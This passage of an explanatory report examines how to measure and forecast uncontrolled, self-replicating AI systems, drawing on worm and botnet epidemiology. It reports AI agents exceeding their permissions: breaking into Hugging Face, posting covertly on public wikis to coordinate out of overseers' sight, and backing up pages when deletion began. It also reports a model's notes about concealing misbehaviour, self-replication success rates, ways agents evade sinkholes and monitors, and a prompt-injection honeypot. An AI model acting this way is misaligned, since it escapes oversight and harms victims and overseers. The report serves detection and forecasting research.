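| Claude Opus 4 | 2 / 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 / 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 / 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 0 / 47 | 0% | 0% |
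| GPT-5.1 | 0 / 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 / 36 | 33% | 15% |

The Qwen models' weights are public, so these models could copy themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights and installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The 81% for Opus 4.6 is therefore its success rate at installing a Qwen model, not at copying itself. Those Qwen copies would be the next to spread, and Qwen succeeded only 19% of the time on the same target. In the logistic model, every infected machine spreads the worm equally well, but here the second generation would be much worse at spreading than the first.

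Each copy took between 30 and 60 minutes to make. In the longest demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. It made the three hops in 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per hop, from one prompt and with no further human help. However, each copy attacked only one further machine, so the chain ended with four copies. If every copy had kept attacking at that pace and always succeeded, there would have been eight.

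The demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but one completed chain is little evidence of how often it would happen. For Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate fell to 9% at the second hop and 6% at the third, where the targets had different flaws. The targets were also easy. The researchers had planted a simple flaw in each, left login details for the whole machine where the agent could find them, and installed no defences. The prompt named the target, so the agent didn't have to search for one, and every target had hardware that could run the model.

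### How success rates compound

Suppose every copy tries to copy itself once an hour, roughly the pace in Palisade's tests. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, the population multiplies by 1 + p every hour, so one copy becomes (1 + p)^n copies after n hours. After ten hours, there would be about 1,000 copies (2^10) if every attempt succeeded, and about six (1.2^10) if 20% did.

| Success per attempt | Copies after 10 hours | Hours until 1,000 copies |
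|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,024 | 10 |
| 81% | 377 | 12 |
| 33% | 17 | 24 |
| 20% | 6 | 38 |
| 6% | 2 | 119 |

A fairly modest change in p can produce a tenfold difference in the number of copies after ten hours, so small improvements in a model could invalidate a forecast. But the last column shows that a low success rate only delays growth. At 20%, there would still be 1,000 copies in under two days, provided that targets don't run out and nobody removes any copies.

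Those provisos matter more than the success rate. A copy that succeeds in 20% of its hourly attempts must survive for five hours, on average, to replace itself. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. If copies lasted that long, each would make 240 attempts, and the reproduction number would be 0.2 × 240, or 48. That is probably too high for this kind of program, because a 119-gigabyte transfer and a sudden rise in GPU use are both noticeable. Air and colleagues point out, however, that both are routine at companies that work with AI.

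### Offensive capability at the end of 2026

By December 2026, the best models could break into much harder targets than the ones in these experiments. On 1 December AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, about a simulated company network that its designers had hardened and built without a deliberate way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it unaided in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack on Hugging Face, never succeeded. AISI had first seen a model beat its smaller, weakly defended network only that April.

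The conditions still favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, there were no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the agents some extra access at the start. Even so, the result weakens the objection that AI-driven worms only work against flaws that researchers have planted. The 44% and 33% success rates from earlier in the year came from small models, so forecasters shouldn't treat them as a ceiling.

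Breaking into a machine is only part of replication. OpenAI keeps the weights of its Astra models private, so an agent running on one of them could take over every machine it attacked without making any copies of itself.

### A vulnerable population that changes

In the logistic model, N is the number of machines with one particular flaw, and it can only shrink, as owners install the patch. An AI-driven worm can use any flaw that its AI model can find and exploit. N then depends on the attacker's ability as well as the state of the machines, and it can grow during an outbreak.

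The number of machines a worm can infect can grow during an outbreak if the worm reads new security notices and exploits the flaws they describe. Guan and colleagues added three machines with weaknesses that became public in April and May 2026, after their model's training data ended. When the worm was given the published information while running, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

Copies can also make it easier for each other to take over machines. The Toronto worm shared the passwords it found, so taking over one machine sometimes gave it access to another. Whether a machine was vulnerable therefore depended on which others the worm had already reached, which conflicts with the assumptions of a fixed population and random contact. Later copies may also be more capable. According to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article about Anthropic research in the Chinese technology outlet 量子位,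 agents that received debugging notes from earlier generations got a model running on a new device up to 84% of the time, compared with 45% without notes.

These effects would speed up an outbreak, but others would slow it down. For example, the worm takes over the easiest machines first, so its early success rate overstates how well it will do against the rest. Because K could rise or fall, a rate measured on the first day of an AI-driven outbreak would be a poor basis for predicting the second week. Code Red's K also changed, but over days, and mainly because people installed a patch.

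### Scarce hardware

A worm like Slammer could run on any machine it could infect, but an AI system that carries its own model needs one of the much smaller set of machines that can run that model. The Qwen models in Palisade's tests needed one or two data-centre GPUs. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck to self-replication outside the laboratory is likely to be finding GPU servers that are both reachable and exploitable. If only 50 such machines exist, growth stops at 50 copies, even if millions of other computers have the same flaw.

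The Toronto worm partly avoided this limit because copies on weak machines could use a model running elsewhere. Only five of the 33 machines were supposed to have GPUs. The number of infected hosts can then keep rising while the capacity to plan attacks stays the same, so each copy has to wait longer to use a model. In that case, a count of infected machines would overstate the system's growth. A system that rents its machines has a different limit, since it can add them only as fast as it can pay for them.

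In research by Anthropic in October 2026, Zhou and Freeman studied whether small models could run without GPUs on cheap household devices (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, 2026). Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that they bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter model across them. The model produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, so a 1,000-token answer would take 43 minutes.

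The researchers had set up the TV boxes themselves, but in other tests agents did the setup. A model with nine billion parameters got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In an isolated network of eight emulated Android devices, the larger open-weight model GLM-5.2 spread a small model to all eight in four of five trials, and to seven in the fifth. Zhou and Freeman treat this result as an upper bound because the devices' debugging connection required no login. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that the tests left out some security steps.

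Zhou and Freeman say that no full rogue replicator exists yet. They found that models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them, and projected that small models would match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026. They expect a replicator on household devices to have a doubling time of days. If it doubled every three days, it would spread from one device to two million in about two months. This is far slower than Slammer, but there would be no central server to shut down.

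Kimwolf, a real botnet made up largely of cheap TV boxes and routers, peaked at roughly two million devices. At 15 devices per copy, a botnet of that size could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model. According to 量子位, the researchers estimate that their combined computing power would equal about 40 H100s, a common type of data-centre GPU. Removing the hardware limit in this way would produce alarming infection counts, but the system would have less computing power than a small AI company.

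### The case that this is ordinary malware

Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, calls the threat in Anthropic's warning less novel than it seems, and there is a good case for this view. Worms have copied themselves without human help since 1988, and Nimda already had several ways of getting in. The AI-driven versions are slow and bulky by comparison. Palisade's agents needed at least half an hour to make a copy, more than 200 times Slammer's doubling time, and had to move up to 119 gigabytes, where Slammer sent 404 bytes. In every experiment, a person released the program and told it to spread. On this view, defenders need to do what they should have been doing anyway, such as patching machines and separating networks.

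Guan and colleagues reply that earlier worms carried a fixed list of flaws, so patching those flaws was enough to stop them. Defenders have no such list to patch when a worm works out a new attack for each machine, and AISI's December result makes this difference harder to dismiss. The sceptics' argument about speed is weaker than it appears, since a program that doubles every few hours can still spread widely in the ten days a company takes to notice it.

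For measurement, the sceptics are largely right. If a criminal releases an AI-driven worm, researchers can count newly infected machines each day, just as they did for Code Red. They would have to extrapolate more carefully, but the rate would mean the same thing. Neither the rate nor an infection count would show whether the system was uncontrolled. A forecasting question about loss of control that relied on the rate could therefore resolve yes for an outbreak that the sceptics could fairly call ordinary malware.

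### Systems that do not spread

K combines how often a copy tries to spread with how often it succeeds. For Code Red, how often a copy tried was a property of the code that researchers could measure. An AI agent may decide not to try at all, in which case K is zero however capable the agent is.

In Palisade's experiment, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused the task in 327 of 421 runs at the third hop, and only six runs produced a working copy. The success rate is 6% excluding refusals and 1.4% including them. The lower figure is the relevant one for growth, since a copy that refuses doesn't spread. But it isn't a stable property of the model, which refused in none of the 114 runs at the second hop. Palisade could often avoid refusals by describing the task differently, for example as a security competition.

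A system acting on its own aims might have good reason not to copy itself, since each new copy is another chance for someone to notice it and a single copy may be enough to achieve those aims. Air and colleagues distinguish a model's capability to replicate from its propensity to do so, but measured only capability. They cite AISI's finding that scores on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, while no model attempted to replicate spontaneously. An observer would therefore see a spread rate of zero if no uncontrolled system existed, if one existed but couldn't copy itself, or if one could but didn't.

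Rapid growth in a count can also be mistaken for self-replication. In July 2026, the number of OpenAI agents posting on their shared message board went from one to 53 in about three hours, a doubling time of 31 minutes, which is comparable to Code Red's. But OpenAI had launched all of those agents, and the count rose as they found the board and joined in. None of them had copied itself.

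## Sinkholes and other sensors

Infection counts and spread rates come from an instrument's logs, which can include only the machines that the instrument detects. For botnets, the instrument is often a sinkhole.

### How a sinkhole works

Bots have to know where to fetch their orders, so the malware's author writes one or more web addresses into the program, or a rule for generating new ones. Defenders can exploit this in four steps:

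1. Analysts take apart a captured copy of the malware and work out which web addresses its bots will contact.
2. They gain control of one of those addresses. Sometimes the operator has neglected to register it. Otherwise, a court may order its transfer, or the company that sold it may agree to hand it over.
3. They change the address's entry in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names, so that it leads to their own server.
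4. The bots keep calling at their usual times, and the server logs every call.

A log entry contains at least the time and the network address the connection came from. Many bots also send an identifier or details of the computer so their operator can keep track of them. Torpig's bots did, so researchers could count infected machines as well as addresses.

Even a well-run sinkhole misses part of a botnet. In Help Net Security's *The difficulties in sizing up botnets*, Jose Nazario of the security company Arbor Networks points out that an offline bot doesn't contact the sinkhole. Some internet providers also help infected customers by redirecting them to the providers' own sinkholes, so those machines never reach the researchers' server. The sinkhole misses bots that use a different command address too, and everything that happened before the defenders took over.

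Sinkholes therefore tend to measure a botnet late in its life. CircleID's *Botnet Metrics and Calibration*, by the security researcher Gunter Ollmann, compares them to rain gauges, which are accurate at one point but cover very little ground. They work only after defenders have defeated or replaced a botnet's command server. Ollmann suggests using them to calibrate a broader instrument, the records that internet providers can keep of DNS lookups. A lookup shows only that someone asked for a command address, but providers can record lookups for many botnets at once. If a provider estimates from lookups that one botnet has infected 1,500 customers, and a sinkhole finds 1,000, the provider could reduce its figures for other botnets by a third, as long as their bots look up addresses about as often.

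### Mega-D and Kimwolf

In late 2009 the security company FireEye cut the large botnet Mega-D off from its command servers and redirected the bots' connections to a sinkhole. eWeek reported that 487,430 addresses in 214 countries connected within about five days. Because 51% of the connections appeared to be unique, FireEye estimated that the botnet had roughly 250,000 machines, but it recorded only 48,785 active bots on the busiest day.

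Those figures are hard to reconcile. Five days with at most 48,785 bots each add up to fewer than 244,000, even if no bot connected on more than one day. Even approaching the estimate of 250,000 would require an almost entirely new set of bots every day. If the typical machine changed its address once a day, the correction for changing addresses described earlier would give about 81,000 machines, which is much closer to the busiest day's count. FireEye's researchers advised treating the result with caution.

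The technique was still in use 16 years later. In early December 2025 the Chinese security firm XLab took over one of the command addresses of Kimwolf, the botnet of TV boxes, and recorded about 1.8 million network addresses on the busiest day. Kimwolf had other command addresses, so the sinkhole covered only part of the botnet.

### Unused addresses, decoys and crawlers

Some sensors don't depend on a command server. For example, researchers can monitor a large block of internet addresses that no computer uses. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so most of the traffic comes from malware trying addresses at random or from misconfigured machines.

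It is easy to calculate how quickly such a monitor notices an infected machine. If the machine tries r random addresses a second, and researchers monitor M of the 4.3 billion possible addresses, the average wait until the first contact is:

wait = 4.3 billion / (M × r) seconds

A Code Red machine tried about six addresses a second. A monitor covering 1/256 of the internet would receive its first probe from that machine after about 43 seconds on average, and one covering 65,536 addresses after about three hours. But the formula only works for random targets. An agent that reads about a company and then attacks only that company's servers might never contact the unused addresses that a monitor watches.

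A honeypot is a decoy machine set up to be attacked. It responds to intruders, so it can record their commands as well as their arrival. It covers much less than an unused address block does, because someone has to run each decoy and make it convincing.

Peer-to-peer botnets have no command server to take over. Each bot keeps a list of other bots and passes orders to them. Researchers measure such a botnet by crawling it. They imitate a bot, ask one machine for its list, then ask every machine on that list for its own, and continue until no new bots appear. Nazario notes that researchers must know the bots' protocol to do this, and that strong encryption can stop them. A crawler also has trouble reaching bots behind home routers, which often block incoming connections.

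Microsoft got its count for Blaster by inspecting computers directly, which requires a description of the malware to search for. For AI, the obvious thing to search for would be a file of weights, but finding the Qwen weights from Palisade's tests on a computer would prove very little, because they are public and many people have them for ordinary reasons.

### Where an AI system would have to call

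Sinkholes and address monitors work only if infected machines call a predictable place or scan at random. Botnet operators let their machines call a predictable place because they need some way to reach thousands of machines they don't own. Whether an AI system has to do either depends mainly on where its weights are.

An agent that uses a developer's hosted model must send a request to the developer at every step. These requests arrive on the developer's own computers, so it doesn't have to take over an address to receive them. They contain far more than a bot's call to a sinkhole, including the task and the results of earlier actions, and the model's replies contain the agent's planned next steps. If a criminal's AI-driven worm used a commercial model, the model's provider could count the accounts involved and cut them off.

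Providers have trouble knowing which requests to read because nearly all of their traffic is legitimate, whereas bots have no innocent reason to call a sinkhole. Automated monitors can help. OpenAI states that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the July attack on Hugging Face as unsafe. The agents ran without those safeguards because the company was testing what the models could do unrestrained. An unauthorised agent inside a developer's systems could similarly escape the monitors.

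A self-hosted copy does not need to contact an outside server, because it can send all its requests to a model on the same machine, where no provider will see them. Several copies would have to exchange messages to coordinate, but they could do so through an ordinary public service.

The July agents did something like this even though they were not self-hosted. After they took over some of Hugging Face's machines, a script on those machines checked a public dataset for new orders every five seconds. The calls were as regular as any bot's, but they went to a dataset on Hugging Face's own website. According to noze, the agents never set up their own server, and they also passed commands through more than 100 single-use addresses at a public service for capturing web requests. Defenders could not have seized a command address without seizing part of a legitimate website, and only the companies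 running the services could have counted the callers. Even with the logs, a plain text search recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets because of how the agents had encoded the traffic.

Existing malware sensors are most promising for detecting copies on hacked machines. If the copies spread by scanning widely, monitors and decoys should record them as they would any worm. But if the copies choose their targets one by one, the owners of those machines may be the only people who could notice.

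### Who could observe what

Several organisations could each observe part of an uncontrolled AI system.

| Observer | What it could record | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Every request, with its text and account | No view of weights running elsewhere |
| Cloud company | Customer, hardware rented, amount of traffic | An AI system may resemble any paying customer |
| Payment firm | Who paid whom, how much and when | No knowledge of what the purchased server runs |
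| Victim | Logins and commands on its own machines | May not know which model was responsible |
| Decoy operator | Everything an intruder does on the decoy | Only intruders that visit |

The cloud company's records are probably the most useful for finding a self-hosted copy. A payment firm has less evidence, because a server costs the same whether an AI system or a student rents it. Either company might confirm someone else's suspicion, but neither is well placed to count uncontrolled systems from scratch.

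Victims have better evidence of wrongdoing, since they know which logins and commands they didn't authorise. But they may not be able to tell a language model from a person using good scripts. Hugging Face did recognise an autonomous agent system within days, although it couldn't determine whether the underlying model was a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or one that anyone could download.

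### Decoys for AI agents

Palisade has built a honeypot to tell AI agents apart from other attackers. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes a decoy server for remote logins with two added tests. The first uses prompt injection, a technique that attackers normally use against AI systems. The server's replies include instructions for language models that an ordinary script would ignore, and Palisade counts any visitor that complies as a potential agent. Palisade then checks response times, since scripts respond almost instantly and people usually take longer than a model does.

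The decoy recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight potential agents in about three months. By December 2025, the project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 attempts, 14 potential agents and three confirmed agents, which had passed both tests. That is less than one potential agent per million attempts. The share hadn't grown, with eight potential agents in the first 8.1 million attempts and six in the next 8.5 million.

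Even 14 is probably too high as a count of agents. The dashboard lists the source of each potential agent, and the 14 attempts came from only seven network addresses. Two neighbouring addresses account for six of the attempts. The total could easily represent half a dozen people trying out a tool.

The decoy could also have missed many agents. A capable model may recognise the planted instruction and ignore it, and an agent with a particular goal has little reason to break into an unknown server that holds nothing of interest. Palisade's figures are decent evidence that AI agents were a tiny part of indiscriminate hacking in 2025. They are much weaker evidence about agents that choose their targets, and they end before the large gains in AI's hacking ability in 2026.

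Another approach is to offer something an agent needs. The security company Zenity set up decoys that looked like unprotected access points to AI models. According to Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction*, several outsiders used them for free computing power. One group ran a workflow of five agents through a decoy after using up its paid credits elsewhere. Another user accidentally sent a session of OpenAI's coding agent Codex through a decoy, revealing a scanner searching the internet for more such access points.

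People were behind those cases, but an uncontrolled system that was short of money might use a decoy too. The decoy's owner would then be its model provider and could read its requests. A system with enough hardware of its own wouldn't need to take that risk.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face intrusion

The July incident is the best test so far of how these observers perform. OpenAI, as the model provider, had by far the most information and had been receiving warnings for weeks. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. After the package store failed on 4 July, responders discovered that agents had gained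 administrator control of it. When testing resumed, the managers responsible for detecting incidents still hadn't understood why the message board mattered.

The attack on Hugging Face began on Saturday 11 July. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), several of the company's security systems produced signals, but nobody raised their priority enough to reveal the full attack while it was under way. Hugging Face credits the discovery to an AI-assisted system that connected the signals. The company cut off the agents on Monday 13 July and has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

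On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

OpenAI's decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when its monitoring tool flagged unusual activity connected with the package store. Agents were then attacking OpenAI's own systems, separately from the break-in at Hugging Face. Staff began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face logins in files that agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the logins after the attack (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline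 of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*).

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public statement of 21 July that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That was true of the activity on 19 July, but only Hugging Face's records connected OpenAI with the earlier attack. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role much later. Hugging Face would still have had a good lead, because its evidence included the name of OpenAI's package store.

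The length of the delay depends on which events one chooses as the start and end:

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' first command on Hugging Face's machines, 11 July | Hugging Face cuts them off, 13 July | 46 hours |
| The same command, 11 July | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | Just under 8 days |
| Agents regain internet access, 8 July | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | 11½ days |
| OpenAI staff see the board in use, around 26 May | OpenAI finds its link to the attack, 20 July | About 8 weeks |

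Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats the earlier alerts as signals the company missed or failed to act on, which favours the longest estimate of the detection delay. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, puts the delay at about a week, counting from the break-in. A forecasting question about how quickly a developer will detect an incident needs to specify which delay counts. Otherwise, one side can argue that OpenAI noticed the problem before the attack began and the other that it took over a week.

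On 19 July agents also read 956 secrets from an OpenAI system, including credentials for the sensors of the tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI's account gives no indication that the agents disabled the tool, but a sensor inside the system under attack is more vulnerable to the attacker than a sinkhole on someone else's network.

### Time to detection elsewhere

Security companies call the time between a break-in and its discovery the dwell time. The median of ten days that Palisade's researchers cite is typical of recent years. The security firm Mandiant found a median of 11 days in the 2024 cases it investigated. The median was ten days when victims discovered the intruder themselves and 26 when an outsider told them.

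By that standard, Hugging Face was quick and OpenAI was ordinary. But the agents worked much faster than most human intruders. According to OpenAI's reconstruction, they went from one worker to administrator access across several of Hugging Face's clusters (groups of machines managed together) in under 13 hours. They finished that stage well before Hugging Face responded on Monday.

Experts disagree about whether existing detection tools are good enough. Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent* calls the attack loud and argues that the same signals reveal human and AI intruders, though the AI ones move faster. Sophos sells such tools, but Hugging Face's experience partly supports the argument, because the signals were there and the company had no one to act on them over the weekend. The argument applies less well to an agent that tries to avoid detection, and the July agents were working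 on a test with a time limit.

Dwell times have a more basic flaw as a guide to hidden AI systems, because they include only intrusions that someone eventually found. Suppose companies discover 60 of 100 intrusions, half of those within 11 days. The published median will be 11 days, even though companies have found only 30 of the 100 intrusions by then and will never find 40 of them.

### Estimating the cases nobody has seen

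Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate a population they can't count in full. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch are marked. The method also works with two lists of incidents.

Imagine that model providers have recorded 40 cases of uncontrolled AI agents and that victims have recorded 30, with six cases on both lists. The providers' list then contains six of the victims' 30 cases, or 20%. If the victims' cases are a fair sample of all cases, the providers have recorded about 20% of the total as well. Since 20% of the total is 40, the total is about 200. In general:

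total = (first list × second list) / cases on both lists

The two lists contain 64 different cases between them (40 + 30 − 6), so an estimated 136 cases are on neither. Forecasters could use this method to estimate how many cases incomplete records have missed. The estimate is imprecise when the overlap is small. One more shared case would lower the estimated total from 200 to 171, and one fewer would raise it to 240.

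The method is reasonable for a worm that scans at random. Two monitored blocks of unused addresses act like two catches, because an infected machine that contacts one is neither more nor less likely to contact the other. A faulty random number generator can break this independence, as Slammer's would have, but researchers can find the fault by studying the worm's code.

Cases of uncontrolled AI are unlikely to meet the same conditions. Suppose that 100 of 200 cases are conspicuous and the other 100 are so well hidden that neither providers nor victims can find them. Lists of 40 and 30 would then come entirely from the conspicuous half and would share about 12 cases. The formula gives 40 × 30 / 12 = 100, which correctly counts the conspicuous cases but omits every hidden one, and the error could not be detected from the two lists. The example is plausible because a system that tries to avoid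 detection will tend to avoid several kinds of sensor at once.

The lists must also be independent. If providers warn victims about the cases they find, more cases will appear on both lists and the estimate will be too low. With 15 shared cases instead of six, it would fall from 200 to 80. The estimate will be too high if victims that have told one organisation see no need to tell another, because fewer cases will appear on both lists. Having only two shared cases would raise it to 600.

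Existing lists of AI incidents already have this problem. In May 2026 METR published 44 cases in which agents from major developers had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The developers had supplied much of the information, so METR's list would overlap heavily with their own, and the estimated total would be misleadingly low. METR has since asked companies to log such incidents systematically, which would make each list more complete but wouldn't make the lists independent.

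Finally, someone has to recognise when two entries describe the same case. On 18 July 2026, Hugging Face had recorded an attack by unknown AI agents, and OpenAI had recorded agents misusing a package store during a test. A researcher comparing the two records would have counted two incidents with no overlap, so the formula would have required dividing by zero.

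## Adaptive behaviour and recognising the same system again

Researchers have to match records within a single outbreak as well as between lists. Monday's and Friday's counts can show growth only if both are counts of the same malware. Analysts can usually establish that for a worm or a botnet, but it is often unclear what "the same" would mean for an AI system.

### How analysts recognise malware

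The simplest way to recognise the same malware again is to compare code. A signature is a pattern of bytes that appears in every copy of a program and almost nowhere else. Slammer sent the same short program to every machine, so one signature was enough to identify it. If the code differs, analysts can compare infrastructure, since two programs that connect to the same command server probably have the same operator. They can also look for protocol quirks, which are small oddities in how a program communicates, such as a misspelt word in every request. A quirk often survives changes to the rest of the code because the operator's server is written to handle messages in that form.

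Malware authors have been trying to defeat signatures since around 1990. Polymorphic malware encrypts most of its code with a different key in each copy and varies the short routine that decrypts it. Metamorphic malware rewrites its whole program, for example by replacing instructions with others that have the same effect. Antivirus companies responded by running suspicious files in a sealed environment and watching what they did. This worked fairly well, because a disguised worm still exploited the flaws its author had chosen and contacted the servers its author had set up. But counting became harder, because anyone who counted distinct files could count one family as thousands of different programs.

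Researchers who imitate bots to measure a botnet can also be counted as bots by other researchers. Kanich and colleagues described this problem in *The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem* (2008), after building a crawler for the peer-to-peer botnet Storm. Storm's bots found each other through a network that ordinary file-sharing programs also used, so a crawler collected harmless users along with bots. It also picked up other outsiders, including some who were feeding the network false entries to disrupt the botnet.

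False bots hardly affect the count of a large botnet. The 114 suspected researchers and other false bots that the Torpig team removed made up only 0.06% of its count. The same number of false visitors would far outnumber the 14 potential agents in a small count like the one from Palisade's decoy server.

### What stays the same in an AI system

An AI agent's weights are its closest equivalent to a worm's code, but they are a poor signature because unrelated agents may run the same public model.

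One system can also change all of its parts. Suppose an agent is running a public model on a rented server in January. In February it moves its notes and money to another company's server. It switches to a better model in March and rewrites its harness in April. Anyone who had been trying to stop the agent since January would still be dealing with the same system, but an analyst comparing files would conclude that a new system had replaced it.

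Agents' behaviour can vary a lot even when they aren't trying to disguise themselves. In Palisade's replication tests, Air and colleagues found that agents moved and configured their copies in different ways. An ordinary worm's writer fixes those steps in the code, and such details give analysts protocol quirks to look for.

An agent's behaviour may still reveal which model it uses. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tested 14 leading models on information-searching and shopping tasks, and found that a website could identify the model from an agent's actions and their timing. Fayolle, Bouhenniche and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, propose unmasking web agents by combining fingerprints from several layers. James Stanley, who sells bot-detection reports, writes that measures meant to hide a bot often help to identify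 it, because different bots use different measures.

These methods are useful for telling agents from people, or one model from another, but they don't show that two visits came from the same system. If a million customers use a model, its fingerprint only narrows the search to those customers, and a system that switches models will no longer match it.

### A system's own records

An observer could try asking the system or reading its logs. The researchers who studied the Torpig botnet relied on reports from the bots, which were reasonably trustworthy because the botnet's operator needed them to be accurate. Guan and colleagues could not assume that their self-rewriting worm would report accurately, so they checked all 33 machines directly, which they could do because they owned them. Outside a laboratory, an investigator would need every machine's owner to cooperate.

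METR found that some of the agents' records in the Hugging Face incident were false. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes a related problem that OpenAI has since disclosed. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes to its future self about concealing mistakes and misbehaviour, including an instruction to be transparent "only if asked". Such notes are good evidence that one run influenced another, but they also give an investigator reason to distrust whatever the later run reports.

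An agent's statements about its identity are even weaker evidence. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an account that presented itself as an AI agent, edited Wikipedia and volunteered its operator's full name. Some editors suspected that the account was a person playing a joke. One of them argued that this made no practical difference, because Wikipedia would respond the same way in either case. That is reasonable for a website's moderators, but a forecasting question about AI agents would resolve differently depending on whether the account was an agent or a person.

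### The abandoned German wiki

In late August 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen were searching the web for unauthorised AI activity when they found a much larger example. They published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on 4 September. Von Arx runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Larsen co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*.

The researchers began their search by guessing how agents would behave. According to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, they asked another AI model, Kimi K3, where an agent meant only to read the web might still be able to write. It suggested old wikis, among other places. The researchers found their main evidence on DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

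The researchers think OpenAI gave its agents difficult research questions and permission to read websites but not to post on them. The agents found ways around this restriction on older sites. They began posting links on DSEwiki on 24 May, after making test edits on another wiki on 11 May. A moderator cleaned up the pages on 2 June. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the following week.

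The agents had time limits on their tasks and used the wiki to pass answers and sources to one another. They also kept pages that helped them work out when their sessions were about to end. On 19 June one agent noticed that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and agents made backup copies under names beginning with ZZZ. The editing stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst on a different topic on 1 and 2 July.

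SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives figures of roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki and about 18,000 across all the sites in the report. The agents used more than 3,700 names, averaging fewer than five posts per name. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how many agents there were, since an agent can use several names or share one with other agents.

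### How the researchers identified OpenAI

*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, Reuters) describes several pieces of evidence that the researchers combined to make their case. The accounts worked faster than people could, concentrated on the kind of technical question that AI companies use in tests, and referred to themselves and each other as agents. About half had names that suggested a connection with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".

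All of this supports the claim that they were AI agents, but a prankster or another company's agents could have chosen the same names. The network addresses add only a little evidence. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies.

Visits by observers contaminated the data on Storm, but in this case they provided the most persuasive evidence. On 21 June, addresses on OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the wiki the way a person would, and the agents stopped editing the next day. The wiki had not yet received any publicity, so it is hard to see why OpenAI staff would have looked at it unless they knew about the agents.

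OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Two people told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier. In a post on X, which SiliconANGLE quotes, OpenAI wrote that it had historically treated misalignment largely as a research question, to be covered in its research publications.

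### The search for more sites

Within hours of the report, volunteers were using its data to look for more sites. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to an AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases that the wiki agents had used. Wiedermann-Möller belongs to Swarmchasers, an online group that claimed to have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*.

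Other investigators got different totals. Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the work of six individuals or groups in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, found messages on at least ten sites. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 that OpenAI had not disclosed, and Von Arx's group counted 23 that no one had reported before. Reuters could not verify every claim, but all the investigators it interviewed agreed that there were more than ten sites.

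Most of the finds were small. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that agents made close to 30 edits on the chemistry wiki between May and July. Investigators also found more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites, where agents were working together on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. The Swarmchasers could not connect most of the new sites to any company, and much of their material had no independent confirmation. Axios reported that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki, although Reuters' account of the admission refers to "wiki sites".

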